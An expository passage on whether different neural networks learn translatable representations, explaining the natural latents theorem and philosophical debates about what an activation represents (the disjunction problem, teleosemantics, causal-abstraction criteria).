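The candidates so far describe a network that already exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead which of one model's hidden variables could always be translated from another model's, whatever the other model's design. They consider two models, Alice's and Bob's, that predict the same two observations, X_1 and X_2, such as two patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Each model explains the observations with a latent, a variable that is not observed directly.

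The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities to every combination of X_1 and X_2.
- Mediation: once the latent is known, X_1 and X_2 are independent. The latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X_1 alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X_2.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The bicycle's colour is a natural latent if each patch shows it and the patches have nothing else in common.

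Suppose the models agree and both latents satisfy mediation. The theorem states that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To see why, suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy. It can then be calculated from either observation, as f_1(X_1) or f_2(X_2), and the two results are always equal. They are also equal in Bob's model, because both models give the observations the same distribution. If Bob's latent is held at one value, X_1 and X_2 are independent by mediation, so f_1(X_1) and f_2(X_2) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

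The redundancy condition is also necessary. Bob could use either X_1 or X_2 as his latent, since once he knows one variable, the other adds no information about it. Alice's latent is a function of each variable alone only if it satisfies redundancy.

Bob's latent can contain more than Alice's, such as a scratch visible in only one patch, so translation may work in only one direction. If both latents are natural, translation works in both directions.

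The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, Bob's latent leaves an uncertainty of at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits about Alice's. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is almost always the same in both batches, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty over which side that is.

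Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report "rain" or "dry" and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of reports sometimes occur, so the only variable that each report determines exactly on its own is a constant. A constant cannot explain why the stations usually agree.

Natural latents pass the coordinate test by definition, but the theorem does not address the other two. It guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be as complicated as Sutter and colleagues' maps. It also doesn't establish whether or where a network stores the latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, because any other variable that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information. They do not test this on neural networks. To test it, one could train different architectures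 on artificial data with a known natural latent, then check whether linear probes recover it more consistently than other variables that are equally useful for the task.

### What is a representation about?

Even a description that passed all three tests might not settle what a representation is about. In July 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML* used the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to raise this objection to claims that networks are converging on a model of reality. Suppose an activation occurs when a network sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the activation means "dog" and that the horse causes a mistake, but the activation correlates even better with "dog or horse in poor light", which would make it correct in both cases. A second network with the same pattern of activations has the same ambiguity, so the similarity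 between the networks cannot resolve it.

One reply is that content depends on function. In teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and in animals this function comes from evolution. Networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from success and failure can also establish functions. This account works well for a classifier trained on labelled photographs. Training reinforced the activation because it helped to identify dogs, so responding to a horse is an error. The function is less clear in a language model trained only to predict text, where the same activation might represent dogs or the kinds of sentence in which people write about dogs.

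Another reply is based on how the rest of the network uses the activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria for an internal state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. In the puzzle network, h_1 and h_2 show whether the first pair matches, and the later layers use them to find the answer. The swap made them wrong about the first pair, which made the answer wrong.

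Mistakes are harder to identify in a trained network that nobody has altered. If the network fails on some inputs, one can write a more complicated causal model that includes those failures and fits the network perfectly. According to that model, the network never misrepresents anything, so the disjunction problem returns as a choice between two causal models. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler model may still be the better explanation if it predicts more about new cases, or if the larger system treats the failures as errors and tends to correct them. They also take the meaning of the network's inputs and outputs as given, so their account explains only what the states in between represent.

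Experiments can test some of this. Suppose a model identifies an image of a horse in poor light as a dog, then receives a clear photograph of the same animal. If the "dog" activation disappears and the model corrects its first answer, the model has treated that answer as a mistake. This would be evidence that the activation represents "dog" rather than "dog or horse in poor light", especially if restoring the activation also brought back the wrong answer.
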